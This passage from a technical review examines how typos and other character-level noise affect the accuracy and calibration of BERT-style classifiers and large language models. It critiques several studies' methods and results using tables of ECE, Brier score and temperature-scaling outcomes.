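where $d$ is the measured shift between the clean and noisy texts. They measure it in two ways. One uses entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and largest for a flat one. The shift is the relative increase,

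$$d = \frac{H_{\text{noisy}} - H_{\text{clean}}}{H_{\text{clean}}},$$

averaged over the texts. If entropy goes from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, $d$ is 1.5 and a clean temperature of 1.03 becomes 2.58. The other measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of outputs that is zero when both have the same distribution.

| Task and model | ECE, entropy version | Temperature | ECE, MMD version | Temperature |
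|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 0.040 | 3.51 | 0.027 | 2.30 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.035 | 3.20 | 0.034 | 2.24 |
| AG-News, BERT | 0.029 | 2.53 | 0.039 | 1.82 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 0.032 | 2.14 | 0.038 | 1.58 |
| Emotion, BERT | 0.076 | 2.69 | 0.155 | 1.39 |
| Emotion, RoBERTa | 0.068 | 2.98 | 0.163 | 1.62 |
| Average | 0.0464 | 2.84 | 0.0758 | 1.83 |

Both versions beat ensemble temperature scaling, the best of the existing methods, which had an average ECE of 0.0959. The entropy version roughly halved that average. The paper's abstract gives a 46% reduction, which differs slightly from the reduction in the average because it is the mean of the six percentage reductions. For BERT on Emotion, the entropy version performed about as well as ensemble temperature scaling at the mildest noise strength and clearly better at the other four.

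The formulas are hard to use on a deployed system because they compare each noisy text with its own clean version. A researcher who added the noise has both, but a company that receives a misspelled review has only the misspelled one. If a spelling corrector could supply the clean version, it would be simpler to classify that instead. The method has the advantage of needing no labels for the noisy texts, and in principle an engineer could also drop the pairing. Average entropy and MMD can both be computed for two unrelated sets of texts, such as last year's clean validation set and this week's reviews. But a change of subject, length or difficulty would then count as noise too. Zhang and colleagues report no test of this unpaired version, so the ECE values in the table can't be assumed to apply to a deployed system.

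Averaging the relative increase in entropy across messages also lets a few messages with very low initial entropy dominate the result. For example, a message whose entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.5 has a relative increase of 49. Comparing the average entropies of the two sets would be more stable.

The entropy rule has a more basic weakness. In a two-class example, a film review classifier is 95% confident and 95% accurate on clean text, and 80% confident and 80% accurate on text with typos. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases and needs no correction. But its entropy rises from 0.199 to 0.500, so the rule sets the temperature to 2.52 and lowers confidence on the noisy text to 63%, which creates a calibration error of 17 points. If a classifier instead stays 99% confident however many typos there are, its entropy doesn't change, so the rule doesn't correct it, even though it needs correction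 most.

The method works when confidence falls with accuracy but not far enough, as it did for BERT on Emotion. Even then, the correction can be too large or too small. For BERT on QNLI, the entropy version used a much higher temperature than the MMD version and had a higher ECE, which suggests that it overcorrected. On Emotion, the MMD version barely raised the temperature and left most of the calibration error. An engineer would need labelled noisy texts to choose between the versions, and could use those texts to fit a temperature directly.

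A single temperature for a whole batch is also a compromise if some messages are clean and others are full of typos. At the 50% setting, even perfect recalibration would leave BERT with about 31% confidence and 31% accuracy.

### Whether typos do more damage than synonyms

Of the four noise types, CharSwap lowered BERT's accuracy on Emotion the most, and EDA lowered it the least. CharSwap also led to by far the highest temperatures under the entropy rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that character noise is more threatening than the other types and harder to calibrate.

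That would follow if a given setting did the same amount of damage in every recipe. Zhang and colleagues describe no step to match the damage across recipes, and they note that the shift varied far more with CharSwap than with the others. A mismatch is likely because CharSwap can put a typo into almost any word that isn't a stop word, whereas the WordNet and Embedding recipes can change a word only if they find a suitable replacement. Some EDA texts keep all their words and differ from the originals only in word order.

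One of the paper's own examples points to a further difference. It follows a 16-word message about feeling confident of being able to look after a baby through all five CharSwap settings:

| Setting | Words damaged | New edits | Edits in total | "confident" | "baby" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 (6%) | 1 | 1 | confident | baby |
| 20% | 4 (25%) | 3 | 4 | confdient | baby |
| 30% | 6 (38%) | 4 | 8 | confdiet | bby |
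| 40% | 6 (38%) | 6 | 14 | conDdiet | pbby |
| 50% | 6 (38%) | 6 | 20 | clonDdiet | pYbby |

TextAttack never changes a word twice in one run, so it must have run more than once to damage "confident" repeatedly. The number of new edits at each setting matches TextAttack's rounding rule for a 16-word text, up to the limit of six words that aren't stop words. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have applied each setting to the output of the one before. The edits accumulate, much as in a nested design, but the percentages no longer match the share of damaged words. In this message, that share stops rising at 38%, and the top two settings only add errors to words that are already misspelled.

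If other messages are similar, the heaviest CharSwap noise is unlike ordinary careless typing. Few people would write "clonDdiet", and a reader who hadn't seen the earlier versions might not recognise the word. Part of the fall in accuracy from 52% to 31% may therefore come from messages that nobody could classify. Such heavy noise also makes the comparison with synonyms less fair, because a synonym of a synonym is usually still a readable word.

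A higher ECE for CharSwap at the same nominal setting may only reflect a larger drop in accuracy, because a less accurate model has more room for overconfidence. To find out which type of noise makes calibration harder, an evaluator could set the strength of each type so that accuracy is equal, for instance at 70%, and then compare ECE.

### Results since 2023

Most later work on encoders and misspelling still focuses on accuracy. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, cites a 33% loss in RoBERTa's text classification accuracy under synthetic misspellings. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT with PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image. It gives every model the same corrupted texts, at typo rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and measures how much accuracy each one loses.

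Evidence on ensembles comes mostly from text without added noise. On a sentiment task, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.13 for dropout and 0.11 for an ensemble of three separately trained output layers that share a single fine-tuned BERT. If the input contained typos, all three layers would receive the same distorted vectors, so they might make the same mistakes with the same confidence more often than independent networks would. *UAT-LITE* (2026) lists full ensembles among the strongest methods for calibration, but also notes the resources needed to train and store several models. No published study seems to have plotted the calibration of independently trained BERT models against the typo rate.

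*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports calibration under 20% character typos for several small decision models, which return a probability for each option the user lists. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 10 points and its ECE rose by 0.030. The 95% interval for that rise runs from −0.02 to 0.09, which is compatible with both no change and a serious loss of calibration. On yes-or-no questions from HANS, a test in which relying on overlapping words can lead to wrong answers, ECE fell by 0.014. The paper's explanation is that typos break up the matching words this shortcut depends on. That is plausible, but the interval again includes zero, and results at a single noise level can't show how calibration changes with severity.

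In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Laya, an encoder-based decision model, on short requests to a digital assistant, such as asking about the weather or deleting a list. Using clean requests, he set a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of the model's answers should be correct. He set it cautiously, requiring a lower bound on accuracy, not just the estimate, to reach 95%. He repeated this for many samples of clean requests and counted how often the threshold failed on other requests. The "mixed" noise combines typos with swapped words, missing punctuation and missing accents.

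| Laya version | Language | Accuracy, clean | 10% typos | 10% mixed | 20% mixed | Thresholds that fail, clean | Thresholds that fail, 10% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.0% | 0% | 100% |
| As released | English | 81.6% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 1% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 0% | 97% |

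A failure rate of 100% shows how often the thresholds miss the accuracy target, but not by how much. The fine-tuned model is right on 97.3% of clean requests, so it can answer nearly all of them and still meet a 95% target. When noise lowers its overall accuracy to 93.9%, it can meet the target only by declining more requests, and it probably falls short by about one point. The released English model loses twice as much accuracy, yet its thresholds fail far less often. Even on clean text, it has to decline many requests to reach 95%, and noise probably pushes more doubtful requests below the threshold.

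Swapping neighbouring words or removing punctuation alone had almost no effect, which may help explain why EDA did so little damage to BERT. In a separate test, Brom used a program to search for the most harmful typos, and a single typo changed the fine-tuned model's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. The model's median confidence in the decisions overturned by the search had been 0.9999. Random typos are much less harmful than chosen ones, but a spelling mistake can evidently change a decision even when the model is highly confident on the clean text.

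Brom applied a random type of noise to half of the training requests, which raised accuracy under 10% mixed noise by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 points in English, with no measurable loss on clean text. The Portuguese gain recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. He advises setting thresholds on requests that contain the same kind of noise as the real traffic. This may be less necessary for large language models, since in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) a correction fitted on clean French text still improved the probabilities on misspelled versions.

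## Experiments on large language models

A fine-tuned classifier has one output per class, so its confidence can be read directly from those outputs. A large language model writes text one token at a time, so an evaluator has to choose how to measure its confidence. The evaluator can list the possible answers in the prompt and compare the probabilities the model gives them, or ask the model for a figure such as "80% sure", which researchers call stated or verbal confidence. A third option is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the model gives the same answer. These measures can differ, so a finding about how typos affect one of them may not hold for the others.

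### Lightly damaged French

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, by Jiaming Yu and colleagues, uses listed answers. The benchmark contains 4,200 French questions, each in a clean, a low-intensity and a high-intensity version, and the high-intensity version keeps all the edits of the low one. (MulTypo, a generator of keyboard typos for several languages, also offers several strengths, but its published results cover only task performance.) The questions come from seven tasks with two to five answer options, including rating Amazon reviews, reading comprehension, mathematics and choosing the more moral of two actions. Each question gets one kind of damage:

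| Variation | Example | Words changed, low | Words changed, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing apostrophes | d'un → dun | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Missing accents | divisé → divise | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Keyboard typos | tous → touq | 5.0% | 10.1% |

These are realised severities, which Yu and colleagues measured after the edits. A keyboard typo replaces one letter, never the first, with its neighbour on the French AZERTY keyboard. The program does not edit numbers, and it rejects typos that produce another common French word, since these could change the meaning, as "not" becoming "now" would in English. Two language models screened every question, and three people checked those that failed, plus a random 5%. They replaced only four questions and their variants, so changed labels should have little effect on the results.

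The prompt ends with the French for "The correct option is (", and the evaluator looks up how probable the model finds each continuation, "A)", "B)" and so on. With $s_y$ as the average log-probability of the tokens in continuation $y$, the probability of that answer is

$$p_T(y) = \frac{\exp(s_y/T)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, 1 by default. If four options have averages of −0.3, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.0, their probabilities are 68%, 20%, 7% and 5%.

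Averaging log-probabilities over tokens affects the scores if the tokeniser splits "A)" into two tokens. The bracket is almost certain after the letter, so the average is about half the letter's log-probability, and halving every score is the same as setting the temperature to 2. ECE values from this method are therefore hard to compare with those from a study that scores only the letter.

Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models (8 to 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma-3 models (4 to 27 billion) on 3,360 of the questions. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

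| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, high | ECE, clean | ECE, low | ECE, high | Brier score, clean | Brier score, high | NLL, clean | NLL, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96% | 72.17% | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.370 | 0.388 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39% | 77.08% | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65% | 79.97% | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.276 | 0.289 | 0.506 | 0.529 |
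| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41% | 61.07% | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.242 | 0.597 | 0.608 | 1.123 | 1.130 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86% | 74.70% | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.168 | 0.394 | 0.407 | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66% | 78.04% | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.368 | 0.379 | 0.873 | 0.897 |

At high corruption intensity, the six models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points of accuracy. The Brier score and NLL rose with intensity in all six, while ECE rose in some and fell in others.

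Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues made 48 comparisons with the clean results and corrected for multiple comparisons. After correction, the loss of accuracy was significant only for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at high intensity. The rises in Brier score and NLL at high intensity were significant for all three Qwen3 models. Gemma-3 had no significant changes in any metric, and no model had a significant change in ECE.

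Gemma-3-4B lost slightly more accuracy than Qwen3-14B, 1.34 points against 1.31. The losses differ in significance because more of Gemma-3-4B's answers changed. The noise turned 5.3% of its answers from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right, compared with 2.7% and 1.4% for Qwen3-14B. The formula for paired differences gives standard errors of 0.52 points for Gemma-3-4B and 0.35 for Qwen3-14B. Many answers can therefore change even when the net loss is small. At high intensity, 11.5% of Gemma-3-4B's answers changed, counting changes from one wrong answer to another.

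The averages also combine variations with very different effects. With keyboard typos alone, the loss at high intensity ranged from 0.89 points for Qwen3-32B to 4.02 for Qwen3-8B. Missing accents in the same share of words lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only about 0.6 points. Many French speakers leave out accents online, so those spellings are probably common in the models' training data, whereas a typo such as "touq" is probably rare.

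### What ECE hid

ECE barely changed because confidence fell by about as much as accuracy. The table gives the changes from clean to high-intensity text in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.79 | −1.03 | +0.76 | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.31 | −1.46 | −0.15 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.68 | −1.41 | −0.73 | +0.80 |
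| Gemma-3-4B | −1.34 | −1.10 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.16 | −0.81 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.63 | −0.49 | +0.14 | +0.19 |

For the Gemma-3 models, the last two columns almost match, as expected when a model is overconfident in nearly every bin. ECE rose by similar amounts for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-8B became more overconfident, while Qwen3-32B lost twice as much confidence as accuracy. Qwen3-32B was often underconfident even before the text was corrupted. On clean reading comprehension questions, for example, it was right about 95% of the time with an ECE of about 0.10. Overconfidence can account for at most about 0.05 of that, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

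Qwen3-32B became less confident, so the probability it gave to the correct answer fell slightly further than Qwen3-14B's. Its NLL therefore rose more (0.024 against 0.018), even though it lost only half as much accuracy.

Qwen3-14B is the clearest case of a change that ECE did not reflect. In the bin for confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, its mean confidence was about 46% on both the clean and the high-intensity questions, but its accuracy fell from 50.91% to 33.58%. The model went from slightly underconfident to very overconfident in that bin, while its overall ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

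The bin had little effect on the ECE because it is small. Counts of 56 correct out of 110 and 45 out of 134 would produce exactly these percentages, though the true counts may differ. A bin of 134 answers is 4% of the test set, so a 12-point gap adds only 0.005 to the ECE, and modest improvements in bins with more answers can outweigh that. With these counts, the 17-point fall would have a standard error of about 6 points. Yu and colleagues also picked this example out of dozens of bins. The example is good evidence that ECE can hide a local change, but weak evidence that such changes are common.

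Noise mostly changed answers that models had given with low confidence. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers to clean questions by the margin between its two highest probabilities. At high noise intensity, the quarter with the smallest margins accounted for between 63% (Gemma-3-4B) and 94% (Qwen3-32B) of the answers that became wrong. This is encouraging for companies that send uncertain cases to a human reader, although they would see only the margin on the damaged text. The finding applies only to random damage, since the typos that Brom found by searching overturned even very confident decisions.

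Wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence became slightly more common at high noise intensity in three of the models and slightly less common in the other three. For Gemma-3-4B, they made up 24.6% of all answers on clean text and 23.3% at high intensity. About two thirds of its mistakes on clean text were made with high confidence, which is a much bigger problem for users than the effect of the typos.

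### When a temperature fitted on clean text still works

Yu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on the clean versions of 840 other questions, then applied it to the damaged test questions. ECE, Brier score and NLL improved for all six models at both intensities. The table also gives the temperature fitted on high-intensity text.

| Model | Temperature from clean text | Temperature from high-intensity text | ECE at high intensity, uncorrected | ECE at high intensity, clean temperature |
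|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 0.168 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 0.166 | 0.031 |

With this many questions and ten bins, sampling error alone could produce an ECE of nearly 0.02, so the Qwen3 models have little measurable calibration error left.

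This result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that temperature scaling changed almost nothing for BERT on the Emotion messages, although the two look like opposites. Calibration error on damaged text combines the error already present on clean text with the error added by noise. A temperature fitted on clean text can correct the first part, but it contains no information about the second.

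| Model and noise | Error on clean text | Error that noise adds | ECE on noisy text, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on Emotion, 30% CharSwap | slight overconfidence, 0.02 | much more overconfidence, 0.27 | 0.291 → 0.284 |
| Gemma-3-4B, high intensity | strong overconfidence, 0.24 | hardly any, 0.002 | 0.242 → 0.056 |
| Qwen3-32B, high intensity | underconfidence | a little more underconfidence | 0.046 → 0.015 |
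| EVA (image network), severity 5 | underconfidence | overconfidence | rises by 0.034 |

For Gemma-3-4B, noise raised ECE by 0.24 points and temperature scaling lowered it by 18.64 points. Nearly all of that reduction corrected the model's calibration error on clean text, so it is very little evidence of how well temperature scaling handles noise. The Qwen3 models had less calibration error on clean text, and for them the more useful finding is that the best temperature hardly changed with noise intensity.

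The noise changed only a small share of the words and had little effect. Even at the 10% setting, BERT lost nearly 10 points of accuracy on the Emotion messages and needed a temperature of about 1.3 instead of 1.03. The fitted temperatures in the French benchmark also average over three variations, two of which do little harm, so a temperature fitted for keyboard typos alone might have moved more. With 30% or 40% of the words misspelled, the temperature fitted on clean text could easily fail. Qwen3-32B would be especially at risk, because its temperature of 0.82 raises confidence. If its accuracy fell faster than its confidence, as BERT's did, temperature scaling would make calibration worse, as it did for EVA.

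Using a single temperature for each model lowered NLL overall but raised it on some of the seven tasks. Using a separate temperature for each task reversed most of those increases.

Yu and colleagues also ran the questions through LanguageTool, a free spelling and grammar checker, before giving them to the models. At high intensity, this recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points of accuracy, about half the loss for Qwen3-8B. Combining spelling correction with the clean temperature gave a lower Brier score and NLL than either alone, for every model and intensity. The test favours the checker, though, because the researchers accepted only corrections that reversed one of the three kinds of damage, such as replacing a single letter with its keyboard neighbour. Someone correcting real messages wouldn't know in advance which kinds of error to expect.

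### Models that return only a decision

In the preprint *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Julien Delaunay tested five decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models are based on Qwen3.5 language models but answer in a single pass through the network instead of writing a reply. Delaunay put typos into 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words with at least three letters, and left negations such as "not" and "without" unchanged.

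The next table gives results for the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, on about 150 texts per task. The e-SNLI and HANS tasks are to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the third task is to judge how urgent the cases in invented emergency-room notes are. Each task has a multiple-choice format and a yes-or-no format.

| Task and format | Typos | Accuracy change, points | Answers changed | ECE change | 95% interval |
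|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, options | 10% | −6.7 | 9% | +0.008 | −0.03 to 0.06 |
| e-SNLI, options | 20% | −10.0 | 17% | +0.030 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | 10% | −6.7 | 9% | +0.028 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | 20% | −12.0 | 16% | +0.038 | −0.01 to 0.09 |
| HANS, options | 10% | −2.7 | 12% | +0.060 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| HANS, options | 20% | −13.3 | 27% | +0.069 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
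| HANS, yes or no | 10% | −2.0 | 9% | +0.046 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| HANS, yes or no | 20% | −14.0 | 29% | −0.014 | −0.07 to 0.08 |
| Emergency notes, options | 10% | −0.7 | 4% | −0.001 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Emergency notes, options | 20% | −1.3 | 3% | −0.011 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 10% | −1.3 | 1% | +0.013 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 20% | +0.7 | 2% | −0.018 | −0.05 to 0.02 |

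Every interval at 20% includes zero. At 10%, only the interval for HANS with options clearly excludes zero, and the interval for HANS with yes-or-no questions touches zero after rounding. Delaunay reports 18 of these intervals for typos, and about one in twenty would exclude zero by chance even if typos had no effect on calibration. The drops in accuracy on e-SNLI and HANS are much clearer than any of the changes in ECE.

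At a typo rate of 5% of content words, no answers changed on HANS in either format. The test sentences are short, so this rate probably rounds down to zero typos in most of them.

Delaunay attributes the fall in ECE on the yes-or-no version of HANS to the broken word-overlap shortcut. But the version with options uses the same sentences, and there ECE rose by 0.069. The model may rely more on the shortcut in the yes-or-no format, though accuracy fell by about the same amount in both. A simpler explanation is that the model was close to guessing. It answered 65% of the clean yes-or-no questions correctly in the full set of 300, so a fall of 14 points would leave it at about 51%, which is near chance because half the answers are "yes". Its ECE on the clean questions was 0.278, so a reduction of 0.014 would still leave it badly overconfident.

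Larger models generally changed fewer answers when typos were added. With 20% typos on the options version of e-SNLI, Tev1-0.8B changed 17% of its answers, Tev1-4B and Clef-Flash-9B each changed 8.3%, and Nimble-9B changed 5.0%. Size may not be the only reason, because the models come from three companies with different training methods. The two Tev1 models are the closest to a fair comparison of size.

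Anyone who measures the calibration of these models also has to choose the right number. Along with the probabilities, they return a field named "confidence", which isn't the probability of the chosen answer. In the four smaller models it is

$$c = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $K$ the number of options. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the field shows 0.632. Clef-27B uses a different formula, which would give 0.844 for the same probabilities. A company that set its threshold for automatic decisions at a "confidence" of 0.9 would therefore be applying one rule to Clef-27B and another to the four smaller models.

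### Stated and sampled confidence

Delaunay also compared two confidence signals from an ordinary language model, Gemma4-8B. The first was the probability the model assigned to each option's letter. The second was its stated confidence, the probability it wrote for each option alongside its answer. The results are for clean text.

| Task | Letter probabilities: accuracy | ECE | Stated probabilities: accuracy | ECE |
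|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 68.7% | 0.286 | 85.3% | 0.045 |
| HANS | 81.0% | 0.144 | 54.0% | 0.378 |
| Emergency notes | 99.7% | 0.003 | 100% | 0.136 |

Stated probabilities were much better calibrated than letter probabilities on e-SNLI but much worse on HANS. On the emergency notes, the model got every answer right but stated an average probability of only about 86%. Accuracy also changed with the format, so the differences in the table don't come only from how confidence was measured. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on HANS to 0.048 for the letter probabilities but only to 0.168 for the stated ones.

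Because the differences are this large before any noise is added, the French results can't be assumed to apply to stated confidence. An evaluator would have to repeat the test at every severity level. Stated confidence might stay at a habitual 90% while the letter probabilities spread out, or it might drop as soon as the model detects a misspelling, even a harmless one.

Sampled confidence is imprecise when there are few samples. If a model gives its most common answer with a probability of 0.8, the share of that answer in five samples has a standard error of 0.18, and reducing this to 0.05 takes 64 samples. In a graded suite, the evaluator must also keep the corrupted text fixed while sampling. If every sample has fresh typos, differences between the texts cause some of the disagreement between answers, which lowers the measured confidence even if the model is no less sure about any one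 text.

### Raising the noise to test a judge

In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) propose a test for language models used as judges, which label or grade texts in place of people. The test measures a judge's accuracy over repeated runs with fresh noise. They reason that a judge that relies on a text's content should become less accurate as the text gets more damaged. If its accuracy stays the same, it may be using shortcuts or answers memorized from training.

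At severity $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, each token gets an error with probability

$$p(\alpha) = \alpha\,p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest rate in the suite. The program then deletes the word, swaps two adjacent letters, hits a neighbouring key, or inserts or deletes a character at random. The evaluator measures accuracy several times at each severity and fits a straight line,

$$P_{k,r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + \varepsilon_{k,r},$$

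with $P_{k,r}$ as the accuracy in repetition $r$ at noise level $n_k$. The judge passes if the slope $\beta_1$ is significantly below zero in a one-sided t-test at the 5% level.

Khomiakov and Frellsen ran the test on GPT-5-mini, with 20 worked examples in the prompt and five repetitions at each level. It passed on all four text datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | −0.210 |
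| Financial PhraseBank | 3 | −0.369 |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | −0.406 |
| SST-2 film review sentences | 2 | −0.420 |

A slope of −0.42 means a loss of 42 points from no noise to full noise if the decline is linear. IMDB has the gentlest slope, and text length is a better explanation for this than the number of classes, as it was for the word deletions of Desai and colleagues. A long IMDB review can lose more words than a short SST-2 sentence before it becomes unclear. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest instead that IMDB has less room to fall than Yelp, because guessing gives 50% with IMDB's two classes and less with Yelp's five, but SST-2 also has two classes and its slope is the steepest. Deleting words can also remove a "not" and change the correct answer, so even a perfect reader would lose some accuracy.

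The results on tables of numbers were very different. Adding random noise to the figures significantly reduced accuracy in only 49 of 138 classification tasks. The researchers take this lack of response as a warning sign and report that the unresponsive tasks had a lower median accuracy on clean data, 61.8% against 69.1%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −3.6 to 18.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. A lack of response is also to be expected in some tasks, because noise can't reduce a model's accuracy if it is already guessing.

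A flat line is ambiguous for text as well, because a model that reads misspelled words easily will also show little decline at low typo rates. This strength would lower its score on the test. The result depends on how far the noise scale extends and how many repetitions the evaluator runs.

The test doesn't involve the judge's confidence, despite having "calibration" in its name. BERT would pass easily on the Emotion messages, although its confidence at first fell much too slowly. An evaluator could check whether a judge becomes less certain when it should by fitting a second line to mean confidence. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as noise increases, the judge is becoming more overconfident, or less underconfident if it started out too cautious.

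### Reading text with noise after every letter

How much noise a language model can handle depends strongly on the model. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three invisible Unicode characters after every character of a text. They designed this as a defence against cheating in online exams. The question looks normal to a student, but the text copied into a chatbot contains the invisible characters. The three strengths correspond to character error rates of 100%, 200% and 300%, far higher than in any typo benchmark, but every original character remains in order, so the text has lost no information.

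The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models answer in free text. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

| Model | Clean | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, without thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
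| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | – | 70.6% |

Llama 3 models did very poorly on noisy text, and within each family the larger models did better. Noise lowered accuracy more when the text was longer. When Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text before the problem and added one character after each letter of both, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B with thinking turned off dropped from 43.4% to 5.2% with the longest background. The same background without noise lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

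The inserted characters both break every word into single-letter tokens and add junk between the letters. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean problems with each letter as its own token.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
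| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

When a typo split a word that had its own token, BERT often lost the word's meaning. The largest Qwen3 model loses less than three points when every word is split into pieces, so broken tokens probably account for much less of the damage in large models, though they still matter a great deal in small ones.

Many of the answers to noisy problems began with a cleaned-up version of the question. Qwen3-30B with thinking turned off did this in 67% of its answers at the lowest noise strength, and those answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. Easier problems may also be easier to rewrite, so this comparison doesn't prove that rewriting helps. Changing the prompt gave better evidence. Accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% when the prompt told the model to remove the noise first, and reached 78.8% with one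 worked example.

The French benchmark scored the answer options directly, without letting the models rewrite the questions. A model that reasons in writing could repair a misspelled question first, and its accuracy and confidence might then fall less than those results suggest. Zhuo and colleagues measured only accuracy, but their results suggest that a faulty rewrite could warn of a wrong answer. When it was not told to remove the noise, Qwen3-30B solved 93% of the problems it had rewritten correctly and 28% of those it had rewritten with a mistake or an important omission.

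## Comparisons with collections of real spelling errors

Programs produced nearly all the misspellings in the experiments so far. To check whether people's own mistakes affect models in the same way, researchers need texts that contain real errors and also have known correct answers. Such texts are scarce, so many researchers take recorded mistakes from one place and insert them into a test set from another. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, the 2025 survey, treats the result as a separate category:

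| Kind of misspelling | Who made the error | Who chose its place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | a program | a program |
| Hybrid | a person | a program |
| Natural | a person | the same person, while writing |

If a Wikipedia editor once corrected "recieve" to "receive", a program can insert "recieve" into any test sentence that contains "receive". The misspelling is real, but its position and frequency are artificial. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* classifies the "natural noise" of the best-known study in this area as hybrid.

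### Real errors inserted into translated talks

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk tested systems that translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They collected French errors from Wikipedia's edit history, German errors from Wikipedia and the writing of language learners, and Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers. This gave them an average of 2.5 to 2.7 misspellings for each word. They replaced every word in the test set for which they had a misspelling, choosing at random if there were several.

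They also made four synthetic versions. The first swaps two neighbouring letters inside each word, and the second shuffles all the inner letters. Both leave words of fewer than four letters unchanged. The third shuffles every letter of every word, and the fourth replaces one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard.

The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation. The charCNN system builds a vector for each word from its letters, char2char reads and writes single characters, and Nematus works with pieces of words.

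| Language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Swaps | Keyboard typos | All letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 |
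| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

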